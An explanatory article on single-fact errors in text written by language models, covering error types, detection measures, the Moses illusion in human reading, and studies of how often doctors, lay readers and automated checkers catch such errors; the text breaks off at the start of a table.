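# Single-fact errors in AI-written text: why people and automated checkers miss them

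## What a single-fact error is and how detection is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing a fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them for summaries, biographies, reports and answers to factual questions. The text they produce is nearly always fluent but not always true. Researchers usually call the untrue parts hallucinations, which range from an invented court case to one wrong digit in a date.

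A single-fact error, at the small end of that range, is one wrong name, place, date, number or relation in a passage that is otherwise correct and fluent. Usually a wrong detail replaces a correct one of the same kind, such as one engineer's name for another's. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study in which models state what they know about a subject, includes a good example. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 credited a building called the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and put it in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference facts, taken from Wikipedia, contradicted both details. Goff was a real architect who taught for years in Norman, so each wrong detail makes the other more plausible.

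Substitutions make up a large share of what models get wrong. *FactNet* (2026) asked language models 2,000 short factual questions without letting them look anything up. Among the wrong answers, 34% confused one entity with a related one, 28% had the wrong date (a death date for a birth date, say) and 24% had a wrong value in the right unit. A short question, such as when Albert Einstein was born, leaves little room for other kinds of mistake, so the shares in ordinary prose are probably lower. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had students mark the errors in longer answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, all from 2023. Wrong entities still made up 48.3% of the errors.

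This pattern also occurs when a model only has to copy text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that models transcribing historical Uruguayan documents replaced people's names with other people's names and countries with other countries, while the transcripts stayed perfectly readable. Human writers make similar errors. Many of the 234 newspaper corrections in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) concern a single word or number.

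### Where the term stops

Mishra and colleagues classify entity errors and relation errors separately, but both are single-fact errors. In an entity error, changing one entity can make the whole sentence true. A relation error is a verb, preposition or adjective that connects the right things in the wrong way. Their example says that the footballer Lionel Messi acquired the club PSG, when PSG acquired Messi.

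The repair test is useful because it excludes invented passages, omissions and faulty reasoning. An invented passage has no correct detail to put back. Mishra and colleagues give the example of Messi's "famous airplane kick", which can only be deleted. An omission leaves no wrong word on the page. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists omission among its eleven types of hallucination, but finding one means looking for what is absent, which is a different task from spotting a wrong detail. Faulty reasoning draws a bad conclusion from details that may all be correct. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a false picture of the world from a poor plan based on a correct one.

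Some statements are hard to classify because they are literally true but misleading. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, studied computer-written basketball stories. In one of their examples, Marc Gasol leads the Grizzlies with 18 points while Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team, so Thomson and Reiter call this a context error. Their annotators found 19 context errors in 21 stories, compared with 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, goes further and counts as a hallucination any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue, even if it is literally true.

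### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the source

A detail can only be judged wrong by comparing it with a reference. Liu and colleagues call this the reference world, and want the designers of every test to state theirs explicitly. They break a text into claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves, and label each one true, false or unknown relative to the reference world. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a user asks a model where Holmes lives. If the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the answer is wrong when the reference is the passage but right when it is the real world.

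A factual error is a false statement, while an unfaithful statement contradicts the source that the text should follow or has no support in it. Thomson and Reiter had to choose between the two standards because some of their stories included a team's next game, which was not in the system's data. They decided not to count this as an error if it was true, because users care about what is true. That seems sensible for sports news, but a hospital that wants its discharge letters to contain only what is in the doctor's notes would presumably count unsupported statements as errors even when they are true.

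Errors also differ in where they come from. A natural error is one that a model makes in ordinary use. A planted error is one that a person or a model inserts to test whether a checker, human or automated, finds it. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had GPT-4 alter sentences from Wikipedia biographies, for example by changing the founder of the National Awakening Party to the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) uses a similar method for translations from Sinhala, with swapped names, distorted numbers and reversed roles. Planted errors are easy to score because whoever plants them knows exactly which words are wrong, but they may not resemble natural errors, which weakens benchmarks that rely on them.

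### One paragraph, four alterations

The paragraph below is correct in every detail. Its names and figures come from the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*.

> The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened on July 1, 1940, and carried a road from Tacoma, Washington, to the Kitsap Peninsula. Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer, designed its superstructure, with a main span of 2,800 feet. Solid girders 8 feet deep replaced the 25-foot trusses of an earlier plan. In four months 265,748 vehicles crossed. On November 7, 1940, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck apart. Investigators found that the bridge's solid girders and deck had acted like an airfoil.

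Here are four planted errors. Each changes one detail and leaves the rest of the paragraph alone.

| Detail | Correct | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer, designed its superstructure | Othmar Ammann, a New York engineer, designed its superstructure |
| Number | 265,748 vehicles crossed | 256,748 vehicles crossed |
| Place | from Tacoma, Washington, to the Kitsap Peninsula | from Tacoma, Washington, to Vashon Island |
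| Relation | Solid girders 8 feet deep replaced the 25-foot trusses of an earlier plan | Trusses 25 feet deep replaced the solid 8-foot girders of an earlier plan |

Ammann is a very plausible wrong answer for the designer of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. He was a bridge engineer of the same period, and he designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, the first suspension bridge with solid plate girders, on which Moisseiff was the consultant. After the Tacoma Narrows collapse, he sat on the three-engineer federal board that investigated it, and his name comes first on the board's report, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*.

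### What it takes to notice

With trusses and girders swapped, the bridge in the altered paragraph has trusses, but three sentences later investigators blame its solid girders. A careful reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about bridges, but can't tell from it which statement is false. Reiter mentions a medical summary that includes both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father who had colon cancer. One of the two must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. WSDOT's own account contains a similar contradiction. In the text, the George Washington Bridge becomes the world's longest suspension bridge in 1931, but a table on the same page lists its completion year as 1935.

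Readers need outside knowledge to recognize Ammann's name and Vashon Island as errors, because nothing else in the paragraph conflicts with them. They have to know or look up who designed the bridge and where it led. Someone from Tacoma would probably catch the island at once but might well miss the engineer.

A checker can settle the vehicle count only by looking it up in a record. Both numbers are plausible for four months of traffic, hardly anyone remembers either, and a general understanding of bridges doesn't favour one over the other. Even the record needs careful reading, because WSDOT's traffic table lists the correct total next to a daily average of 1,661. At that average, reaching the total would take 160 days, but the bridge was open for only 130.

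How hard an error is depends partly on who is checking. Suppose the main span had become 2,600 feet. A historian of bridges might object from memory. Most people would have to consult a record, and there they would find 2,600 feet as well, since that was the span in the earlier plan by Clark Eldridge, the state's engineer. (A summary of Eldridge's plan with a span of 2,800 feet would have the opposite fault: right about the bridge, unfaithful to its source.)

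Test results give this ordering some support. Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to detect planted errors and sort them by type. It correctly identified 71% of contradictions within a text but only 32% of single wrong recalled facts, which it often marked as correct. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage barely improved its score on these facts. It correctly identified 74% of fabricated entities, which suggests that a made-up name is easier to notice than a real name in the wrong place. The groups were small (66 wrong recalled facts, 152 contradictions), the model got credit only if it also named the right type, and a larger model would know more. The size of the gap may therefore not hold in other tests, though its direction is as expected.

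### Detecting, localising, correcting

Detecting an error means deciding that a text contains one, localising it means identifying the exact words that are wrong, and correcting it means supplying the right ones. A reader can detect the error in the bridge paragraph without identifying "Ammann" as the wrong word, or identify it without knowing who the real designer was. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific answers, treats finding the wrong entity and replacing it as separate tasks.

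Localising an error may have more than one right answer. Thomson and Reiter give the sentence "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points". Replacing the Heat with the 76ers would make it true, and so would replacing Embiid with Josh Richardson. The false statement that Ammann designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge can likewise be corrected by changing the engineer to Moisseiff or the bridge to the Bronx-Whitestone. In a paragraph about the Tacoma bridge, the engineer's name is the error, but if the sentence stands alone, either name could be.

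Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to prefer the reading with the fewest mistakes and settled ties by majority, though 21 of their 418 errors had no majority. Mishra and colleagues avoided part of the problem by scoring detection sentence by sentence, but their annotators still agreed on whether a sentence contained an error only 75.1% of the time, and on the exact type of error 60.3% of the time.

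### The measures

Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct claims | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of real errors that the checker catches: 30 / 50 = 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors: 30 / 60 = 50%.
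- The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the checker wrongly flags: 30 / 950 = 3.2%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. A checker that flagged all 1,000 claims would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. Their ordinary average would be 52.5%, but F1 would be below 10%.

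Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (30 + 920) / 1,000 = 95%. A checker that flags nothing would also score 95%, because it would be right about the 950 correct claims and wrong about only the 50 incorrect ones. Errors can be about this rare in practice. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of GPT-5, 4.5% of the claims from gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, as were 9.6% of those from gpt-5-main.

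Precision also depends on how common errors are in the test, as well as on the checker. If the same checker, with the same recall and false positive rate, is given 500 wrong claims and 500 correct ones, it flags 300 of the wrong claims and about 16 of the correct ones. Its precision rises from 50% to 95%, although the checker has not improved. Half of the texts in Xu and colleagues' test set contain errors, which makes types of error easier to compare, but users can learn little from it about how many false alarms to expect in ordinary text.

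A single overall figure can also hide the fact that a checker never finds a certain kind of error. *Generation Challenges* (2021), which reports the results of a contest to detect mistakes in computer-written texts, therefore gives recall and precision for each type of error. An automatic measure that many earlier papers had relied on could detect only name and number errors, and it caught fewer than 40% of those. Some contest entries did reasonably well on number errors but caught no context errors.

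None of these measures accounts for how much harm an error does. Reiter points out that falsely reporting vomiting in a summary of a medical consultation is a serious mistake if the report is about the patient, and much less serious if it is about the patient's wife. Recall counts either mistake as one error.

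## Why readers pass over a plausible wrong word

Someone who has never heard of Leon Moisseiff can't notice when an account of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge names another engineer in his place. But people also overlook wrong words when they know the right ones. The best-known example is the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", even when they know that in the Bible Noah took the animals aboard. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

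Erickson and Mattson first described the Moses illusion in 1981. Although they warned participants that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer, those who knew the relevant facts still gave the ordinary answer to 52.3% of the four faulty questions, as Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. A second experiment moved the name to the front ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether the statement was true. Participants then missed 26.5% of the errors, so having to find an answer may be part of the problem, but it isn't all of it. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with other names, people missed the error more often if the name was more closely related to Noah, and nobody missed it when the name was "Nixon".

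Most later experiments follow the same plan. Researchers write a set of trivia questions, each in a correct version and an altered one. A participant sees only one version of each question, usually the altered one for half of them, and should reply "can't say" whenever a question makes no sense as it stands. The altered questions are planted errors, and the share that people flag is their recall. Psychologists more often report the illusion rate, which is the share of altered questions that people answer as if nothing were wrong. (The two don't add up to 100%, because some people say "don't know".)

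### Ruling out the simpler explanations

In 1991 Reder and Kusbit tested four explanations of the Moses illusion. Their results, which Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) review in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, gave little support to three of the explanations.

Reder and Kusbit found evidence against the idea that people notice the wrong name and answer anyway because they can tell what the questioner meant. They compared two sets of instructions. One told people to answer the gist of each question and ignore small slips, and the other told them to take every word literally and reject the altered questions. People were faster and made fewer mistakes when they answered the gist. If they had been noticing the errors and politely overlooking them, the literal task should have been easier.

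Speckmann and Unkelbach thought this left some doubt, since people may treat questions cooperatively out of habit, whatever the instructions. They therefore included "can't say" as one of four possible answers to every question, so that rejecting a question was always acceptable. Their 98 students still fell for 49% of the altered questions. The illusion rate in Reder and Kusbit's experiments was 32% to 35%, but those experiments used different questions and participants, so the difference may not mean much.

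Skimming over the name doesn't seem to explain why people miss the error. If it did, they would spend less time on the name when they miss the error than when they catch it. Reder and Kusbit timed people's reading word by word and found no sign of this. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong name when they missed it.

People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark may read "Moses" correctly but fail to recall that it was Noah. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts just before the questions. The participants then knew more of the answers and gave them faster, but they were no better at noticing the wrong words.

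Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain much either. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) point out in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* that one of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments also tested participants separately on the key facts. Excluding the questions where a participant failed that test lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

### How a partial match lets Moses through

The remaining explanation is that people do compare the question with what they remember, but accept an approximate match. In the version that Kamas and colleagues defend, it works roughly like this:

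1. The words of the question activate related memories. "Animals", "two of each kind" and "Ark" all lead to the story of the Ark.
2. The reader checks whether the words fit that story. A word doesn't have to be identical to the one in memory. It only has to overlap with the story by some minimum amount, which depends on the situation.
3. "Moses" overlaps a great deal. Like Noah, he is a biblical character and an old man with a beard, and a famous story about him involves water. The word passes.
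4. The story includes the number of animals, so the reader says "two".

"Nixon" fails at the third step, because a modern politician has no obvious connection with the Ark. Kamas and colleagues add that such a word uses up activation that would otherwise have gone to the Ark story. In a later account by Park and Reder, a failed match prompts the reader to go back and inspect the question carefully, but "Moses" never prompts that inspection.

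Readers are more likely to pass over a wrong word when it closely resembles the right one. Beucler and colleagues wrote two altered versions of each of 20 questions, one with a close substitute (Moses) and one with a more distant one (Goliath). People with unlimited time rejected 30% of the questions with close substitutes and 47% of those with distant ones. They failed to reject even the distant substitutes about half the time, so a wrong word can go unchallenged without being a close match.

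Similar sound alone does little to make readers miss a wrong word, according to the literature review in Büttner (2002), *Moses and the Ark*. One apparent exception is a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. Many people don't notice that the name should be Neil, and the psychologists who devised the question attributed this to the shared surname. Büttner objects that both men were also famous Americans, and that "Armstrong" fits a moon landing whatever the first name.

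Othmar Ammann resembles Moisseiff much as Moses resembles Noah, since both men were bridge engineers connected to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. On this account, even a reader who could name the bridge's designer in a quiz might not notice Ammann's name in place of Moisseiff's.

Memory could hardly work without loose matching, even though it looks like a defect here, because people seldom meet a fact in the exact words in which they learned it. Kamas and colleagues mention S., a man studied by the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria. S. remembered exactly what he saw and heard, so he had trouble recognising faces and voices on the telephone, which kept changing.

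### Flagging more errors without getting better at it

An obvious remedy is to draw the reader's attention to the word that might be wrong. Studies in the late 1980s reported that people rejected Moses more often when, for example, the sentence began "It was Moses who took..." or his name was in capitals. Kamas and colleagues noticed that these studies lacked matching correct sentences ("It was Noah who took..."), so they couldn't show whether people had become better at spotting errors or just readier to object to anything.

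Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates a reader's ability to distinguish wrong sentences from correct ones from their readiness to flag a sentence. Suppose that every sentence gives a reader some feeling that something is off. The feeling is stronger on average for wrong sentences, but the two groups overlap, because some correct sentences seem odd and some wrong ones seem fine. The reader flags a sentence when the feeling exceeds a certain level, called the response criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups. A reader who lowers the criterion catches more errors but also flags more correct sentences, with no change in sensitivity. Recall can rise because of either greater sensitivity or a lower criterion, so the comparison must also include the false positive rate.

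In one of their experiments, Kamas and colleagues asked half of the students to answer the questions and reject the faulty ones, as usual. The other half only had to press a button to say whether each question was faulty. These are the results for questions whose key fact the student knew:

| | Answering the questions | Only looking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Altered questions flagged (recall) | 40% | 62% |
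| Correct questions flagged (false positive rate) | 5% | 11% |
| Sensitivity, A′ (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | 0.792 | 0.827 |
| Bias, B″d (higher = more reluctant to flag) | 0.889 | 0.573 |

Recall rose from 40% to 62%, but the false positive rate doubled. The difference in sensitivity was small and could easily be due to chance. There was a large, statistically significant difference in bias.

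The more common measure of sensitivity, d′, gives a similar result. It is z(recall) − z(false positive rate), where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. Using the averages in the table, d′ is −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39 for the students who answered the questions and 0.31 + 1.23 = 1.54 for those who only looked for errors. The criterion, which is minus the average of the two z values, is 0.95 for the first group and 0.46 for the second. The students who only looked for errors were about as good at telling wrong from right as the others, but they objected much more readily.

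The two groups aren't fully comparable, as Kamas and colleagues admit, because students who answered the questions could say "don't know", while those with the buttons had to choose one or the other. Both groups accepted almost the same share of altered questions as normal, at 37% and 38%.

In another experiment, the students first studied the facts with one word in capitals. The illusion rate was 24% after they had read that "NOAH took two animals" and 33% after they had read that "Noah took TWO animals", but the difference in sensitivity was again not significant. Capitals in the question itself did help. When students saw "MOSES", their sensitivity rose from 0.791 to 0.831 in one experiment and from 0.831 to 0.864 in a repetition, though they also flagged more correct questions. Across these two experiments, they accepted 25% of the altered questions when the wrong word was in capitals,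 compared with 34% when it was not. Attention to the key word can therefore improve detection slightly.

One manipulation lowered the illusion rate without highlighting the word. Just before the question about the Ark, some students answered "What sea did Moses part?" Others answered a question that would apply equally well to Noah, such as which religions study the story of Moses, or an unrelated question. The illusion rate was 30% after a question about a distinctive feature, and 41% to 42% after the others. This time sensitivity rose (to 0.836, from about 0.79) with no significant change in bias. Thinking about how Moses differs from Noah made the mismatch easier to notice, while looking harder at the name "Moses" mostly didn't. Kamas and colleagues conclude that people match features of the word, such as "biblical" or "old man", rather than the word as a whole.

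If this carries over to checking a text, asking "What else did Ammann build?" might be more useful than asking "Is the name right?" This is a guess, because the students were answering trivia questions and didn't know the preceding question was meant to help them.

### Money, print, expertise and time

Lack of motivation to read closely can't be the main cause of the illusion. When Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants win or lose money depending on their answers to trivia questions, the illusion weakened only slightly. However, small sums in an experiment may not motivate people as much as, say, having to sign a report.

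Song and Schwarz (2008) reported in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* that people notice more wrong words when the print is hard to read. They reasoned that easy-to-read text feels familiar, and that people examine familiar things less carefully. In their first experiment, 32 students answered the Moses question. Of the 17 who read it in clear black Arial, 15 answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 who read it in a pale grey script font. A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua (it should have been Jonah). "Whale" or "fish" was the answer given by 14 of 30 students with the easy-to-read print and 7 of 30 with the hard-to-read print.

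In the first experiment, 15 of 17 students correctly answered Switzerland to the study's undistorted question when the print was clear, but only 8 of 15 did when it was hard to read. Nobody called this question faulty, so the hard-to-read print didn't simply make students more likely to flag any question. They seem to have trusted their first thought less, whether it was right or wrong. The drop in correct answers was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

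It would be unwise to expect much from hard-to-read print, because this evidence is thin, with two altered questions and 92 students, and a related, more famous finding has not held up. An earlier experiment had suggested that hard-to-read print helps people solve trick arithmetic problems, but in 2015 Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled its data with those of 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

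Expertise helps readers catch these errors, but not always. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that even experts sometimes take the same shortcut. A person can know a fact well and still not recall it when a sentence contradicts it.

More time to think also helps only somewhat. Beucler and colleagues asked 100 people 20 questions, half of them altered, and had them answer each one twice. People had to give their first answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses. They could take as long as they liked over the second. They got 20% of the altered questions right at first and 36% after thinking, and were wrong both times on 63%.

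When people ended up with the right answer, their first answer had already been right almost half the time (46%). With a four-second limit and a harder pattern to remember, the figure was 28%. This contradicts the assumption of many psychologists that the quick answer is always wrong and that careful thought then corrects it. So some readers notice a wrong word at once, others notice it on reflection, and most don't notice it even then.

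People who fell for an altered question in the first experiment were on average 72% confident in their quick answer, compared with 90% when they answered a correct question correctly, so something in the altered question had apparently bothered them. Their initial confidence was lowest when they later changed their minds, which suggests that the doubt can be useful. But 72% is still fairly confident, and Beucler and colleagues caution that lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean a person consciously detected an error. Someone reading a report for information may never consider how sure they are about each name.

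### When errors are rare and the text is long

In most of these experiments, half of the questions were faulty, and the participants knew to look for faults. Errors in AI-written text can be much rarer. In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, fewer than one claim in ten contained an error.

People are more likely to miss things that they seldom find. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where it is a concern for airport security and medical screening. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a shift in criterion. People could still tell pictures with a tool from pictures without one about equally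 well, but they were more reluctant to say that a tool was there.

This reluctance can be rational. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 1.5, close to that of the students in the table, and wants to make as few wrong judgements as possible. If half of the statements in a text are wrong, the best criterion catches 77% of the errors and flags 23% of the correct statements. If only 5% are wrong, the best criterion catches just 11% of the errors and flags 0.3% of the correct statements. When errors are this rare, most faint doubts are false alarms, so ignoring them leads to fewer wrong judgements. The calculation assumes normal curves of equal width and counts a missed error as no worse than a false alarm. A reader for whom a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary look-up should flag far more statements, but that means deliberately accepting many false alarms.

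Sentence structure may also hide errors. Büttner describes a 1987 experiment by Baker and Wagner that included a sentence about bloodletting's supposed power to rid the body of poisons. A side remark between commas said bloodletting was done "with the aid of rats", when it should have said leeches. People missed the error more often there than in the main clause. Summaries and biographies put many of their names, dates and places in side remarks.

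None of this shows how often readers catch errors in AI-written text, which other studies have measured directly. The Moses experiments used isolated questions and statements, and Büttner found that people rated such sentences as clearly different from sentences in ordinary writing. Some of the differences should make errors easier to catch in a report than in a quiz. For example, a reader of a report doesn't have to produce an answer, and Büttner's experiments confirmed that questions fool people more often than statements do. Other differences make errors harder to catch. The participants mostly knew the relevant facts, while people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

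The experiments also provide little evidence about numbers. The 20 questions in Beucler and colleagues' study cover many kinds of substitution, including a relation ("In what year did Germany win the second World War?") and a month, but none of them alters a figure. Partial matching may not work the same way for numbers, since the right and wrong vehicle counts for the bridge, 265,748 and 256,748, don't share traits such as having a beard or appearing in a Bible story.

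Missing an error can affect what a person later believes. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, students answered trivia questions and then took a test of the key facts, such as who took the animals on the Ark. Students who had seen the correct question, or one that mentioned neither Noah nor Moses, gave the wrong name about 3% of the time. Those who had seen the question with the wrong name in it gave that name 13.8% of the time, and 21.5% of the time for the questions that fooled people most often. The test came only minutes later, and Kamas and colleagues expected the effect to fade.

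## How often people catch errors in AI-written text

Many American doctors can now start from a language model's draft when they answer patients' messages online. More than 100 health systems already use such tools, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The doctor is responsible for correcting the draft before sending it.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited drafts for 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafts contained errors.

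PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one fixed all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% sent it exactly as the AI had written it. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without fixing its error. A clinic therefore can't assume that every edited draft has been properly checked.

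Only one of the four errors was clearly a single-fact error, a typo in the name of a medication. Outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination comes close. The other two drafts failed to recognise an emergency. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only five physicians noticed the second of these failures. The study therefore can't show how doctors would do on wrong names and numbers in general, though most of them did let the misspelled medication through. (Some may have seen it and thought it harmless.)

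Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, probably a higher rate than in ordinary use, but Biro and colleagues still suspect that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one that contained an error. The study was small, with 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, and no patients were at risk in the simulated inbox, so the exact rates may not carry over to real clinics.

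In real clinics, doctors seem to ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they received. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may need more time to edit an AI draft than to write the reply themselves. If that is right, drafts save time mainly for doctors who read them lightly. Low use keeps some errors from reaching patients, but it is weak evidence of how carefully doctors read the drafts they send.

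### Ordinary readers and false answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, studied 419 American adults with no special training. ChatGPT wrote three answers to each of 54 general questions: a true answer, one with a "minor" fabrication that readers wouldn't spot at once, and one with a "major", noticeable fabrication. Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

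| | True answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating without warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Mean rating with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Fabrications rated 1 or 2, without warning | | 25.3% | 48.4% |
| Fabrications rated 1 or 2, with warning | | 31.8% | 57.4% |

A mean rating doesn't show what share of readers caught an error. A mean of 3.29 could come from readers who were nearly all slightly doubtful, or from a majority who believed the answer and a minority who rejected it outright. The share of ratings of 1 or 2 is closer to a detection rate, but it counts "unsure" as a miss, even though an unsure reader might well look the matter up. Someone clicking at random would choose 1 or 2 for 40% of the answers. Readers chose them less often than that for the minor fabrications, presumably because these looked true.

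The minor fabrications weren't all single-fact errors either. In an answer about the colour of the Sun seen from space, ChatGPT changed "white" to "pale violet hue" and also added the word "surprisingly". The extra word may make a reader suspicious or make the odd colour easier to accept, so recall for a substitution with no change of tone could be higher or lower than 25%.

The warning helped a little. It lowered the ratings of both kinds of fabrication but didn't change the ratings of true answers, so readers apparently didn't just become more suspicious of everything. That is better than the result of most Moses experiments, where people who looked harder for errors also flagged more correct questions. However, Nahar and colleagues report only each group's mean rating of true answers, which can hide some extra false alarms. Even with the warning, readers failed to reject about two thirds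 of the minor fabrications, and they were no less likely to "like" or share false answers.

These participants were at least judging accuracy, which many people don't do when they use a chatbot. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it. In their own survey, mostly of people in Germany and Switzerland, 68% of 187 users said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. One respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Among those who had come across hallucinations, 58% described poor content as the main sign. A passage with one wrong name gives no such sign, so people probably remember the cruder errors and underestimate how many they have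 missed.

### Doctors and models on the same notes

Experts should do much better when they know that a text contains at most one error and have been told to look for it. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains one planted medical error. Most come from medical exam questions, where annotators created the errors by inserting a wrong multiple-choice answer. The other 488 are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. In half of these, medical students replaced a correct detail with a similar but wrong one, which had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

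One exam text describes a young man who lost consciousness while pitching in a baseball game. It gives his diagnosis as aortic stenosis, but his examination points to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The substitution is typical because both are heart conditions. Other errors concern the next step in a patient's care, which is more a matter of judgement than of fact. Language models didn't write these texts, but a model's error in a medical summary could look much the same.

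Two doctors each read part of the test set, in which 51% of the notes contain an error. They correctly judged whether a note had an error in 79.6% and 71.6% of cases. Ben Abacha and colleagues also report each doctor's recall for five types of error. Weighted by how common the types are in the test set, overall recall is about 81% for the first doctor and 71% for the second. If their notes contained errors about as often as the whole test set, the doctors also wrongly flagged about 22% and 28% of the correct notes, which would be too many in reviews of real records.

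The doctors found it harder to locate errors than to detect them. Ben Abacha and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the doctor identified the sentence containing the error or correctly judged that the note had none, and the doctors scored 65.9% and 66.8%. On the hospital notes, the first doctor's score fell from 76% for detection to 42% for localisation, which means that in about a third of all these notes this doctor rightly suspected an error but chose the wrong sentence. The planted errors contradict other parts of the note, so the doctor may have noticed a contradiction but chosen the wrong one of the conflicting statements. The second doctor's score on the same kind of note fell only from 77% to 71%.

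The doctors also often disagreed with each other. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) report that both doctors reviewed 242 of the notes. The doctors agreed on whether there was an error in 69.0% of these, and on which sentence contained it in 57.9%. If their scores on the shared notes were similar to their overall scores, both were wrong on only about 9%. A second reader would therefore be quite useful if someone could settle the disagreements, which would affect nearly a third of the notes.

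Some disagreements may be due more to doubtful answer keys than to careless reading. One exam text describes a 50-year-old woman with fatigue, heartburn and mild anaemia who gets a test for hidden blood in the stool. The official correction is to refer her for an endoscopy. The first doctor instead objected to the lack of follow-up on an earlier cervical biopsy, and the second found nothing wrong. Several OpenAI models flagged her vitamin B12 supplements.

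Language models now do nearly as well as the doctors on this test. The most accurate model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, correctly classified 70.2% of the notes as having an error or not. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.9% with the same instructions. The researchers then had GPT-5 look for errors in practice notes, while a second copy of the model read its mistakes alongside the right answers and rewrote the instructions. After many rounds, GPT-5 scored 78.5%.

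*MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several copies of a model. Two copies check each note separately for errors, and if they disagree, a third reads their reasoning and decides. The copies repeat this procedure to find the wrong sentence. With ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, this raised detection from 69.6% to 77.0% and localisation from 31.8% to 71.6%.

| | Right about whether there is an error | Right about the sentence |
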